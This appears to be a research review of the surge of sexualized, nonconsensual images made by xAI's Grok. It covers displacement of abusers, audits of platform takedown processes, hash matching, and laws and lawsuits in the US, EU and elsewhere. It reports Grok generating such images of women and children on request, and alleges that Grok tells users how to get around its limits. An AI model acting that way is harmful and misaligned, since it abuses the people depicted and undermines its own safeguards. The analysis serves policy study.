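### Does blocking one tool only move abusers elsewhere?

According to the displacement argument, people who want these images will get them somewhere, so a company that blocks such requests only sends those people to a competitor. The opposing view is that an easy, free tool with a built-in audience creates abuse that would not otherwise happen.

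These positions differ over the displacement rate, which could be measured. Suppose a block prevents B images on one tool, and the people it stops make M images elsewhere that they would not have made without the block. The displacement rate is d = M/B, and the block reduces the total by B(1 − d), so blocking is pointless only if d is close to 1. If it prevents 100,000 images a day and those people make 20,000 more elsewhere, d is 0.2 and the net reduction is 80,000 a day.

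The rate is probably high for committed abusers. People who train models, run forums or sell commissions can take their skills and contacts with them, and they can copy a deleted model with almost no effort. The moves from Reddit to MrDeepFakes and from one model-sharing site to another fit this pattern.

The Grok surge is the best evidence that many other people behave differently. Nudification sites had offered free images for years, yet @Grok's image output rose fourteenfold at the end of December, and by Oh's count it produced far more sexualized images per hour than the leading dedicated websites. Unless most of its users had already been making similar pictures elsewhere, Grok drew in people who had not bothered to look for a nudification site.

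ISD's data on requests support the same conclusion. ISD found about 428,000 posts on X between November 2025 and April 1, 2026, in which users asked Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance. Most appeared between late December and January 11. After the restrictions, the number fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March. But the trend might have faded anyway, and some users may have moved to Grok's private app or to other tools, where ISD could not see their requests.

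Low cost and ease of use can't fully explain the surge, since nudification sites are also easy to use and often free at first. X also supplied the photographs, examples to copy and an audience. ISD found that a common motive was to humiliate the target publicly, and someone who makes a picture on a private website still has to post it elsewhere to do that.

On 4chan, too, requests seem to depend on supply. The five busiest threads all belonged to active producers, and requests peaked when the most prolific producer opened new threads. Cui and colleagues conclude that producers create demand. That is plausible, but some requesters may have already wanted an image and waited until someone was likely to make it.

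Displacement can also change the harm without changing the number of images. Someone who moves from @Grok to a nudification site no longer automatically publishes the result under the victim's photograph, but may get an explicit picture instead of one showing the victim in a bikini. People might also discover the practice through a popular mainstream tool and look for a replacement when it closes. In that case, blocking the tool late would work less well than never releasing it without safeguards.

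The evidence suggests that blocking a mainstream tool deters many casual users and sends a smaller, more determined group to other tools. But nobody has measured d, and the studies of forums and model-sharing sites mostly cover the people most likely to switch.

### Evidence that could settle the question

Daily traffic to nudification sites around January 8 and 14, when xAI restricted Grok, would be a good first check on whether people moved to those sites. If nearly all of them did, the number of images made there should have risen by about as much as Grok's fell. ISD published only totals for December to February, and visits are only a rough measure of how many images people made. Hosting and payment companies may have better records.

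xAI's promise to block these edits only where the law forbids them offers another test. Researchers could calculate the change in nudification traffic in countries with the block and subtract the change over the same weeks in countries without it. Subtracting would remove the effect of worldwide publicity. The result could still mislead if the countries with the block also had more local news coverage or enforced their laws more strictly, or if users disguised their location.

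Neither test shows what particular people did after a refusal. Researchers could ask them in an anonymous survey whether they gave up, reworded the request or found another service, and whether they had made nonconsensual sexual images before. The survey would need far more respondents than the 24 image makers in Thorn's survey. Repeated surveys of victims would also help because they would cover abuse involving any tool, although they would miss people who never learned that an image of them existed.

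## Reporting and removal: audits of how platforms respond

The person shown in an abusive picture usually has to ask a website to take it down, whatever tool made it. Platforms publish little about how they handle these requests, so researchers have posted test pictures and reported them, and have interviewed people who reported real ones.

### A test of two ways to report

*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of getting a nude picture removed from X. One was X's form for nonconsensual nudity, and the other was a complaint under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that requires platforms to promptly remove material that infringes copyright. Victims sometimes use the DMCA because photographers normally own the copyright in their pictures, so a woman can claim copyright in a nude selfie she took.

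The researchers generated five nude pictures of women who don't exist and used face recognition and reverse image searches to check that none resembled a real person. Ten new accounts each posted all five pictures on X, with hashtags common on pornography. More than a week later, the researchers posed as the women and reported half the posts for nudity and half for copyright infringement. The nudity reports said "This is a photo of me", and the copyright complaints said "I own the copyright to this photo" and added the legal details X required. Both messages said the woman did not consent to the post.

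| | Nonconsensual nudity form | Copyright complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures reported | 25 | 25 |
| Removed within three weeks | 0 | 25 |
| Time to removal | None removed | About 13 to 25 hours, 20 on average |
| Accounts suspended | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, temporarily |

X's policy called for immediately and permanently suspending the original poster of nonconsensual nudity, but the five accounts that the researchers reported for posting it received no penalty or notice.

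X removed all the pictures reported for copyright of any one woman within minutes of each other, so each set of 25 reports may have led to only five separate decisions. This makes the result less precise than 25 removals against none suggests. Chance alone would produce a split of five against none less than 1 percent of the time, so the difference between the routes is still convincing. But zero removals in five decisions is also compatible with a true removal rate as high as 45 percent for nudity reports.

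X's nudity form also asked for official identification, which an invented woman can't have. If X ignored the reports for that reason, it might respond to a real victim. However, X never replied to the nudity reports, even to ask for the missing identification, though it had asked for more information when the researchers submitted a shorter copyright complaint in a trial run. The pictures averaged only eight views each, and X might respond differently to a post that thousands of people have seen.

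The copyright route worked in the test, but it suits few victims. A woman can't use it if someone else took the photograph, and she has to give her name and street address, which X passes on to the person who posted the picture. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Law of One's Own*, trace the problem to the law's purpose of protecting copyright holders. A woman whose photograph was edited with AI may have a claim if she took the original herself, but probably not if a friend took it.

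The experiment took place before May 19, 2026, when US law began requiring platforms to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request. X began directing users to new reporting tools that month, according to The Dallas Express' *Take It Down Act Enforced*. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes three checks of the reporting forms of 16 apps and platforms in the week before the deadline. The checks covered whether victims could find a way to report, but not how quickly platforms acted.

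No researchers appear to have published a repeat of the experiment since the duty took effect. Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*, quotes the experiment's lead author, Li Qiwei, as saying that X responds to "legal pressure, not to their own stated policies". If that is right, a repeat should show that X now removes nude pictures much faster.

### What reporting is like for survivors

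In *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 American adults who had tried to report intimate images of themselves. The cases dated from 2011 to 2024 and included stolen photographs, threats and impersonation. Few of the details concern AI, but people who report synthetic images often have to use the same forms.

Many of the difficulties began with the reporting forms. One person's abuser had stolen erotic photographs, impersonated the victim on Instagram and set up a website to solicit sex from the victim's followers. Instagram's form accepted only one category, so the victim searched online for the violation most likely to get a response. In another case, an impersonator used a picture of a woman in leggings in an account aimed at her Muslim community. She didn't mind other people seeing the picture, but she found it shameful for her community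 to see it. A reporting form that covers only nudity would not account for this harm.

Some victims found that protecting themselves made it harder to report abuse. One woman, whose abuser threatened to share her nude photographs, blocked and unblocked him several times, and Reddit then would not let her report him. On Discord, deleting his messages also deleted the evidence she needed.

To report the pictures, victims also had to look at them again. One victim, whose photographs were stolen in a Snapchat breach, no longer had copies and had to find them on the websites hosting them, take screenshots and submit those. The victim had to repeat this five more times because reports failed or the pictures reappeared, and also worried that the screenshots might be stolen from the company that received them.

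Ten of the 13 said how long it took before they could stop reporting. Three, all minors at the time, needed a day or less, and the other seven needed from several months to two or three years. Platforms may act faster on images of children because the images are illegal regardless of consent, but three cases are too few to establish that, and two other minors needed months. Two of the 13 were still reporting pictures when the researchers interviewed them.

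The researchers recruited partly through a victims' organization and social media accounts that many survivors follow, so they may have heard about unusually difficult cases. But the study left out people who gave up before starting a report. The interviews are better evidence of how reporting goes wrong than of how often it does. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan and Jo, 2026) also describes reporting systems as opaque, inconsistent and burdensome.

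Li and colleagues call these failures "institutional betrayal", a term from psychology for the added harm when an institution that people depend on responds badly to a trauma. A platform can't undo the abuse, but it can reduce the added harm by letting people select several categories, preserving evidence after a victim blocks someone and not asking for the same picture repeatedly.

### Matching known pictures

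Hash matching can spare victims some of this work by finding copies of a picture that someone has already reported. In a simple version, software shrinks a picture to eight rows of nine gray squares. It compares each square with the next one in its row and writes 1 if the first is brighter and 0 if it isn't. This gives a 64-digit code, or hash.

To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions where their codes differ. A smaller copy of a picture might differ from the original in two or three positions, while an unrelated picture would typically differ in about half. The platform chooses a threshold and treats two pictures as a match if the count falls below it. Working systems use more elaborate codes, but the principle is similar.

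Platforms can share the hash of a picture without sharing the picture. With StopNCII, a service for adults, a person's own device calculates the hash and sends only that to the service, which passes it to participating platforms. For CSAM, platforms use databases such as PhotoDNA to check a picture before it becomes public.

Matching works best when many people repost the same picture. If abusers make D different pictures and post each one c times, victims have to report about D × c posts without matching, but only D with perfect matching. When users kept reposting the same pictures of Taylor Swift in 2024, c was large, so matching could have removed most of the copies. In the Grok surge, D was in the millions, and matching could not remove the first copy of each picture.

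If a platform instead stored a hash of the woman's original photograph, a match threshold loose enough to catch an edited version would also catch the original, which she may want to keep online. Li and colleagues note that even ordinary edits to a known picture can defeat perceptual hashing. The US removal duty covers only "known identical copies", according to the FTC (2026), which enforces it.

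Matching also depends on a platform using it well. In the trial runs for the 2024 experiment, a copyright complaint about one picture left an identical copy online, even when the same account had posted both. *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a New York Times test that found users still sharing CSAM on X, including some that authorities had flagged before. Previously flagged images are the easiest kind for a platform to catch, but X may have lacked their hashes, users may have altered them, or X's checks may have failed.

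### Grok's pictures after the surge

Twenty-nine of the 101 sexualized images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still in public posts on X on January 15, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. Grok had posted all of them at least a week earlier. In one case, a user had asked Grok to alter a selfie that a child took before school to show her in a bikini.

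The sampling error is about nine percentage points either way. If the same share applied to all 23,338 images of children that the center estimated, about 6,700 were still online.

The users who requested the pictures may have deleted some of the other 71 percent, so X didn't necessarily remove all of them. Engadget reported that people could still open images through their direct web addresses after the posts were gone, so a victim who saw that a post had disappeared could wrongly believe that the picture had too.

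The 29 percent applies only to images of children. The share of adult images still online was probably higher, because platforms have clearer legal grounds for removing CSAM. Conger and colleagues quote a woman who posted "Immediately delete this" on January 5 about a sexualized picture of herself. The following week, X restated its "zero tolerance" for nonconsensual nudity and unwanted sexual content. By March, however, it had reported only 126 removals in response to Canadian complaints.

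### Appeals to Apple and Google

In January, 28 women's groups and other advocacy nonprofits published an open letter asking Apple and Google to act as well, because most people install the X and Grok apps through their stores. Both companies prohibit apps that produce such images, and both had removed similar apps from smaller developers.

Engadget reported that by late January neither had removed Grok or X, answered its questions or, to its knowledge, publicly acknowledged the issue. Grok's standalone app was reportedly still undressing people in photographs.

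The app stores might have been reluctant to remove X because doing so would have cut off new users of a large social network over one feature. That argument is much weaker for the separate Grok app. Removing either app could not have stopped the abuse by itself, because people could still have used the websites and the copies already on their phones. But Apple and Google could have given xAI a deadline to fix the image editor, and the threat of losing new downloads might have been more effective than removal.

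### The platforms' case

Platforms have reasons not to remove every reported picture. They receive huge numbers of reports, some of which are false, and they often can't tell whether an adult agreed to a picture. X allows consensual nudity, and Indicator observed that some adult content creators asked @Grok to undress them, apparently to attract attention. If someone else reported one of those pictures, a moderator could remove something its creator wanted online.

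In the 2024 experiment, X dealt with the researchers' copyright complaints in about a day, even though it receives more than 150,000 copyright notices a year, or about 410 a day. The number of reports therefore doesn't explain the experiment's results. X could presumably have built a similar process for nudity reports, though outsiders don't know how many of those it gets.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that the surge produced 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, or about 270,000 a day, more than 600 times the number of copyright notices. If people had reported even a tenth of the images, X would have had to judge 27,000 a day. No ordinary moderation team could review that many quickly, but X's sister company was making the images and could have stopped.

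The experiment supports both sides of the argument about false reports. The copyright complaints were false, since they came from invented women with randomly chosen addresses, yet X removed all 25 pictures and suspended the accounts. X was evidently willing to risk removing lawful posts when ignoring a complaint could have legal consequences, so fear of false reports can't fully explain why it ignored the nudity reports.

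But the same result shows how easily someone could use a fast removal system to take down a lawful picture. Li told Hindi that the 48-hour rule could cause "collateral damage" for this reason. WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026) explains that the law protects platforms that remove a picture in good faith, even if it later turns out to be lawful. This reduces the platforms' risk but gives them little reason to protect the person who posted the picture. A platform could limit the damage by hiding a reported picture while someone reviews it, then restoring it if the report was false.

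Disputed consent is hard to resolve for an ordinary nude photograph, which a moderator may see with no history. X has less of an excuse with pictures from @Grok, because it could see the original photograph, who had posted it, who had asked for the change and exactly what they had asked for. When a woman objects to a stranger's request to undress her in her own selfie, there is little doubt about consent. It is harder to determine whether a removal rule covers the resulting picture, and Indicator doubted that bikini pictures would qualify under the US law.

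Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* asks platforms to publish how many removal requests they receive under the new law and what share they reject as invalid. A high rejection rate would support platforms' case that false reports are a serious burden, provided outsiders could check a sample of the decisions.

### Removal when images arrive by the million

Even prompt removal comes after many people have seen the picture. Li and colleagues cite research that attention to online content peaks within 30 hours. A platform that took the full 48 hours allowed by law would therefore remove the picture after the peak, and X's average of 20 hours for copyright complaints was not much earlier than the 30-hour mark. A victim who was asleep or didn't know about the picture would lose more time before she could report it.

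If people make λ pictures a day and each stays online for T days, about λT are online at any moment. At 270,000 a day, a platform that removed every picture 48 hours after it appeared would have about 540,000 online throughout the surge. Not all of these would be nonconsensual, but if a quarter were, that would be 135,000 nonconsensual pictures. Keeping the number that low would require every victim to find and report her picture immediately and the platform to accept every report.

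Faster removal reduces the time each image stays online (T), but only better safeguards before publication, or switching the feature off, can reduce the rate at which new images appear (λ). Removal therefore can't control mass production by a platform's own tool. It remains essential for images from nudification services and open-weight models, because the platform where they appear has no control over how people make them.

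## The record of the law: offences, removal duties, bans on tools and enforcement

A removal duty applies only to the platform where a picture appears. Lawmakers have also created offenses for people who request or share abusive images and, more recently, rules for the companies whose software generates them. Most of these laws are so new that courts and regulators have barely applied them, and the main cases about Grok were still open in December 2026.

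### Offenses for people who make or share the images

American prosecutors long relied on state law. By 2023, 48 states had some law against image-based sexual abuse, according to *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, but Congress had repeatedly failed to pass a national one. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, made it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without that person's consent. The crime includes AI images that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. If the image shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of minors.

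The offense was in force during the Grok surge, but it covers only part of what happened on X. It punishes publishing, so someone who makes a picture and keeps it private doesn't commit it. When a picture became public, xAI's account had posted it, so a user could argue that typing a request is not publishing. The Act also defines an intimate image by nudity, sexual fluids or sexual conduct, which leaves out most pictures of women in bikinis.

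The law in England and Wales goes further. Since January 2024, it has been a crime there to share an intimate image without consent, even if the image is fake. In June 2025, Parliament also made it an offense to create such an image of an adult or ask someone else to create one. The government had not brought that offense into force when the surge began, but announced on January 12, 2026, that it would do so that week. The ban on requests fits @Grok well because the user's own public post is the evidence. The legal definition of an intimate image also includes images of people in underwear or transparent clothing, though it may not cover bikinis.

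In the spring of 2026, Canadian lawmakers amended a criminal-law bill to cover AI-made and "nearly nude" images, but voted down a proposal to add sexualized or humiliating scenes, such as a woman covered in blood or bruises.

Some people who make these images keep close track of the law, but they sometimes get it wrong. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of communities that produce synthetic NCII, quotes a 4chan user who concluded in August 2025 that AI pornography of celebrities was "still legal" in Britain. Making it was legal then, but sharing it had been a crime for more than a year.

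The known arrests over Grok images mainly concern children. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that police had arrested a number of people for using Grok to make CSAM, in some cases after X reported them to the US clearinghouse for CSAM reports. Irish police had 244 investigations into Grok images by March 3, about half related to CSAM. Prosecutors could bring CSAM cases long before these newer laws, so the arrests don't show whether the offenses covering images of adults deter anyone.

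### The American 48-hour rule

The Take It Down Act gave platforms a year to set up a removal process, so the 48-hour removal duty began only on May 19, 2026. Playboy's notice to victims, *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, lists what a valid request must contain: a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief good-faith statement that the person did not consent, and contact details. The victim doesn't need to have taken the photograph, which avoids the main obstacle to using copyright law.

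Victims can't sue a platform under this rule, so they have to rely on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can seek civil penalties. The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites around the time the rule took effect. In September, it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which directs people to a complaint website if a platform hasn't acted after 48 hours. The FTC doesn't appear to have brought a case against any platform so far. Most platforms may be complying, or the agency may be slow to act, but outsiders can't tell which unless it publishes its complaint figures.

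### The free-speech objection to fast removal

Before the Take It Down Act passed, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, and other critics warned that its removal rule would lead to censorship. Since the law protects removals made in good faith and allows only 48 hours to decide, the easiest policy for a platform is to remove whatever people report. Someone could get journalism, art or consensual pornography taken down just by reporting it. Unlike copyright law, the Act's removal process gives the person who posted the material no way to contest a removal and sets no penalty for knowingly false claims.

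Critics also feared that the government would enforce the rule selectively. Trump gave them some reason to in March 2025, when he told Congress he would use the bill for himself because nobody was treated worse online than he was.

Supporters can answer that having no rule also harms victims. In the 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues, X removed none of the pictures the researchers reported for nonconsensual nudity, when no law required it to. A platform can restore a lawful picture a few days after removing it, but it can't undo the views of an abusive one. The rule applies only to intimate images, so most political speech is at little risk. The required signature and contact details may also discourage some false reports.

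These are good arguments for fast removal, but they don't justify the lack of an appeal. Congress could let the person who posted a picture contest its removal without making the victim wait longer for the first decision. Critics fear widespread abuse, but that is still a prediction.

### Inquiries by regulators

Regulators in Britain and the EU already had powers over X when the surge began. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act a week later. The Act requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk that users will see illegal material. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The Act mainly covers services where users share material with one another, so it applies more clearly to @Grok's public replies than to images made privately in the Grok app.

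According to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, Ofcom has previously used these powers to fine 4chan, which is contesting the regulator's right to enforce British law against it.

The European Commission opened its inquiry on January 26. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, including illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to users' physical and mental well-being. It is also checking whether X submitted the separate risk report that was due before launch. On the same day, the Commission extended another inquiry, open since December 2023, to look further at how X's recommendation systems spread content.

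The inquiry still had no outcome on December 3. Vergnolle wrote that day that it would show whether the EU can enforce the law at all, because CSAM is the most clearly illegal kind of content. She noted that American officials were pressing Europe to enforce the law less. She also found that X's risk reports treat the protection of minors mostly as a matter of checking users' ages. Age checks don't protect a child who doesn't use X but whose photograph someone alters there.

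Other authorities used criminal and data-protection law. French police searched X's Paris offices on February 3 in a criminal investigation. Musk failed to appear for questioning on April 20, and prosecutors said they would continue without him. Data-protection regulators in Britain and Ireland opened inquiries in February, and Canada's privacy regulator reached its findings in June.

Japan's government had less power because the country's AI law has no explicit penalties. It summoned X's local subsidiary on January 9 and asked for improvements, but X had not replied a week later.

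### Temporary blocks in Southeast Asia

Three Southeast Asian governments acted much faster by cutting off access to Grok. The table compares these blocks with the EU inquiry.

| Authority | Action | Began | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok | January 10 | Restored access on February 1 | 22 days |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok | January 11 | Restored access on January 23 | 12 days |
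| Philippines | Blocked Grok | January 16 | Restored access on January 21 | 5 days |
| European Commission | Opened an inquiry into X | January 26 | No decision by December 3 | More than 10 months |

Indonesia was the first country to block Grok, but it did so just after xAI introduced its first restrictions. By then Grok had already made most of the pictures in the surge. The blocks may have encouraged the wider restrictions of January 14, but xAI was also under pressure from journalists and other governments.

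Malaysia restored access to Grok after X added safety measures, and the Philippines did so after xAI promised to remove certain tools. Yet in late January, Grok fulfilled most of the requests in the second Reuters test. It may have behaved differently in Malaysia and the Philippines, because xAI said it would restrict some edits by country. Even so, a government that restores access in exchange for a promise gives up its leverage before it knows whether the company will keep it.

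A block also stops people from using the tool lawfully, and it reveals little about what went wrong. The Canadian investigation took months, but it established what the companies had assessed before launch. A regulator could combine the two approaches by switching off only image editing for a few weeks and restoring it once independent tests show that the safeguards work. That would require emergency powers, which some regulators, such as Canada's privacy commissioner, don't have.

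### The EU ban on nudification systems

On December 2, 2026, the EU began to apply a ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent. The ban is part of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes its text. It prohibits selling, supplying or using a system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" to that particular use. A second clause bans systems that make child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

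The ban covers general image generators as well as specialized nudification services. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, explains that general generators need sufficient safeguards if prohibited pictures are a reasonably foreseeable and repeatable result of using them. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of such safeguards. Users had been getting Grok to undress women in images for months before the surge, so xAI would have struggled to argue that the result was unforeseeable.

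Developers still don't know exactly what will count as sufficient. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, five weeks after the ban took effect, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The wording also doesn't clearly cover a woman in a bikini or a clothed woman in a degrading pose.

It is also unclear how the ban applies to open-weight models. The AI Act exempts some open-source software from its rules, but not from its prohibitions. Alexandersson thinks the ban may cover someone who adapts a general model and offers a finished system for undressing people. It is less certain that the ban covers someone who only publishes a model's weights. Alexandersson also reads the ban on use as applying to private individuals, but that reading may not hold, because the AI Act generally exempts people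 who use AI for purely personal purposes.

The ban had little visible effect on its first day. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, in research for Green members of the European Parliament, found that nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online that afternoon. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the tenth, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone. Regulators can hardly close foreign websites within hours, so this count is more useful as a baseline for later checks than as a measure of whether the ban works. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, over 6 million of them from the EU, so blocking the sites there would leave most of their traffic intact.

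The Commission also sent formal requests for information to Apple, Google and Meta, asking how they keep nudification tools from spreading through their services. Much of the enforcement may fall to Ireland, where Meta and Google have their European headquarters. Ireland's AI Office was only five months old when the ban began.

Britain plans a similar law. In December 2025, the government said it would outlaw creating or supplying nudification tools, and it repeated the plan during the Grok surge.

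### Minnesota's ban and xAI's challenge

Minnesota adopted the first ban on nudification tools in the United States. It passed the state senate unanimously and the house with one vote against, and took effect on August 1, 2026. The law bars website operators and software developers from letting users create a realistic image of an intimate body part that the original photograph of an identifiable person did not show, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The state can seek up to $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue for damages.

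As MPR News describes it, the prohibition depends on comparing the original picture with the result, not on consent. Companies can follow it more easily than the EU's rule because their software can compare the two pictures but can't verify consent. However, it would also stop an adult from making a nude picture of herself, so it restricts more lawful expression.

xAI sued on July 27, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech. It calls the law a content-based restriction, meaning one that depends on what an image shows. American courts usually strike these down unless the state proves that they are narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. xAI also argues that the law is overbroad, or prohibits too much lawful speech along with the harmful kind. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026)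 reports the state's answer that the law is narrowly tailored to curb nonconsensual sexual images.

Some of xAI's critics agree with the company about the law. Mike Masnick, who runs Techdirt, thinks people should shun nudification apps and Grok's undressing feature, but considers the law badly drafted and clearly unconstitutional. He also argues that it lets Musk pose as a defender of free speech. An exception for consent would address part of this criticism, though companies would then have to decide what evidence of consent to accept.

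On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law while the case continued. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains that he relied mainly on xAI's roughly three-month delay in suing and on the absence of irreparable harm. He also found "without hesitation" that the balance of the two sides' interests favored the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. These reasons give little indication of whether the law is constitutional.

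xAI appealed, disputing the finding of delay and stating that Grok Imagine had "rigorous protections" against sexualized images of real people. If so, the law would require little change to the product. But even good filters sometimes fail, and 100 failures could cost up to $50 million. On October 2, a federal appeals court suspended the law until it decides the appeal. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it is poor evidence of how the court will rule on free speech.

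### Lawsuits against the companies

Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and SpaceX Super Intelligence (formerly xAI) under existing law in November, accusing them of deceiving consumers. The states say the companies lied when they promised strong safeguards and "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation. The Record reports that the states want civil penalties, their legal costs, the return of illegal profits and court orders to end the practices. The states also allege that Grok can still make nonconsensual sexual images and tells users how to get around its limits, which contradicts what xAI told the appeals court in the Minnesota case.

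To win their deception claims, the states would have to show that the companies' statements were misleading, not just that the filters sometimes failed. The Reuters tests give them some support, because Grok fulfilled most of the reporters' requests just after the companies announced new restrictions. Baltimore had sued in March, also under consumer-protection law. California's attorney general has been investigating xAI since January 14.

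Victims have used several other legal theories. Some argue that Grok is a defective product and that xAI is liable for releasing it without adequate safeguards. On this view, the harm can occur as soon as Grok makes the image, even if no one else sees it. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in California in March after a user turned their pictures into sexual images. They want damages and a ban on Grok producing such material. In Britain, the member of Parliament Jess Asato sued in June for misuse of private information. Vergnolle mentions other accusations, including that xAI trained Grok on CSAM and failed to use "industry-standard guardrails".

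In the United States, the companies may invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. If a user uploads an abusive picture made elsewhere, Section 230 usually protects the platform from a lawsuit over hosting it, but not from federal criminal law.

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act is harder to apply to a picture that Grok made than to one a user uploaded. It protects a service only from liability for other people's content, and it treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating content as a provider of it. In a 2008 case about a housing website, a federal appeals court held that a service loses protection if it materially contributes to what makes the content illegal. A victim can argue that Grok did this by generating the naked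 body, since the user supplied only an ordinary photograph and a one-sentence prompt. The companies can answer that the user chose the target and the result, and that Grok only carried out instructions, as photo-editing software does.

The victim's argument seems stronger, since the part of the picture that causes the harm did not exist until the model made it. xAI's own @Grok account also posted the pictures. But even if a court allowed a claim against xAI for making them, it might still protect X from liability for keeping the posts online. The deception claims partly avoid this problem because they concern what the companies said about their own product.

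### xAI's lawsuits against users

In July 2026, xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualized images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). MPR News later reported that the company had begun suing users who it says evade Grok's technical blocks.

Such lawsuits fit xAI's position that users are mainly responsible. They could have some effect, because a few people made many of the abusive images in the Delft sample. But hundreds of others in the sample had only one confirmed case each, and a company is unlikely to sue that many people. A lawsuit also comes after the harm, and it doesn't settle whether xAI should have prevented it, since the user and the company could both be liable.

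### Did American regulation reduce the abuse?

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested whether activity on three forums fell after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on April 28, 2025. The deepfake site MrDeepFakes closed a week later, so they treated the two events as one. They counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025 on 4chan and on two forums they call Website A and Website B.

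The researchers accounted for general changes in a forum's traffic by building a "synthetic control" for each deepfake section from other pornographic sections of the same forum. The control is Σ w_j x_jt, where x_jt is the number of posts in comparison section j in week t. The researchers chose nonnegative weights w_j that add up to 1 and make the control closely follow the deepfake section before April 28. The estimated effect is the gap between the two afterward.

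To test whether such a gap could arise by chance, they repeated the calculation for each ordinary section as if it had been the one affected. They then ranked the sections by how much the gap grew after the date. If the deepfake section ranks first of N, the p-value is 1/N, the probability that it would rank first if the events had no special effect on it.

| Forum section | Average posts a week over the study | Average weekly gap afterward | p-value |
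|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | About 10,300 | +3,294 | 0.10 |
| Website A, AI and other fakes | About 1,570 | +737 | 0.04 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | About 920 | +103 | 0.02 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | About 220 | +17 | 0.54 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | About 490 | −65 | 0.17 |

Activity clearly rose in two of the five sections. The 4chan result is weaker because only ten sections could be ranked, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.10. 4chan was also offline from April 14 to 25, just before the House vote. On Website B, users choose their own tags, so some may have switched from "Celebrities" to "AI-generated" without posting more.

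The researchers conclude that the events shifted activity between sites without reducing it. The figures are good evidence against a large, immediate deterrent effect, but they don't show that the law or the closure caused the increases. On Website A, the rise began in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. Users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to a British compliance deadline on March 16. Better AI tools could also explain the rise, since they would increase deepfake posts without affecting the ordinary pornography in the comparison group.

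The study also ended almost eight months before the 48-hour removal rule took effect, and the researchers found no evidence of removals on these sites. It therefore covers the passage of the law and the closure of a major site, but not enforcement by a regulator. A similar analysis around May 19, 2026, would better test the removal rule.

Even an enforced rule might do little on some of these forums. Website A has no formal process for removing content, and its registration records point to Belize. Posts on 4chan disappear within days, often before anyone could process a removal request, but users can save the pictures first. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro compare this with two 2018 American laws against sex trafficking. Two large advertising sites closed soon after Congress passed the laws, but within months commercial sex advertising and visits to offshore sites had increased.

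*It Takes a Forum* therefore recommends stricter rules for the payment processors, model-hosting sites and file-sharing services that these communities need. The paper warns that badly written rules could also harm lawful users, as it argues online age checks have done.
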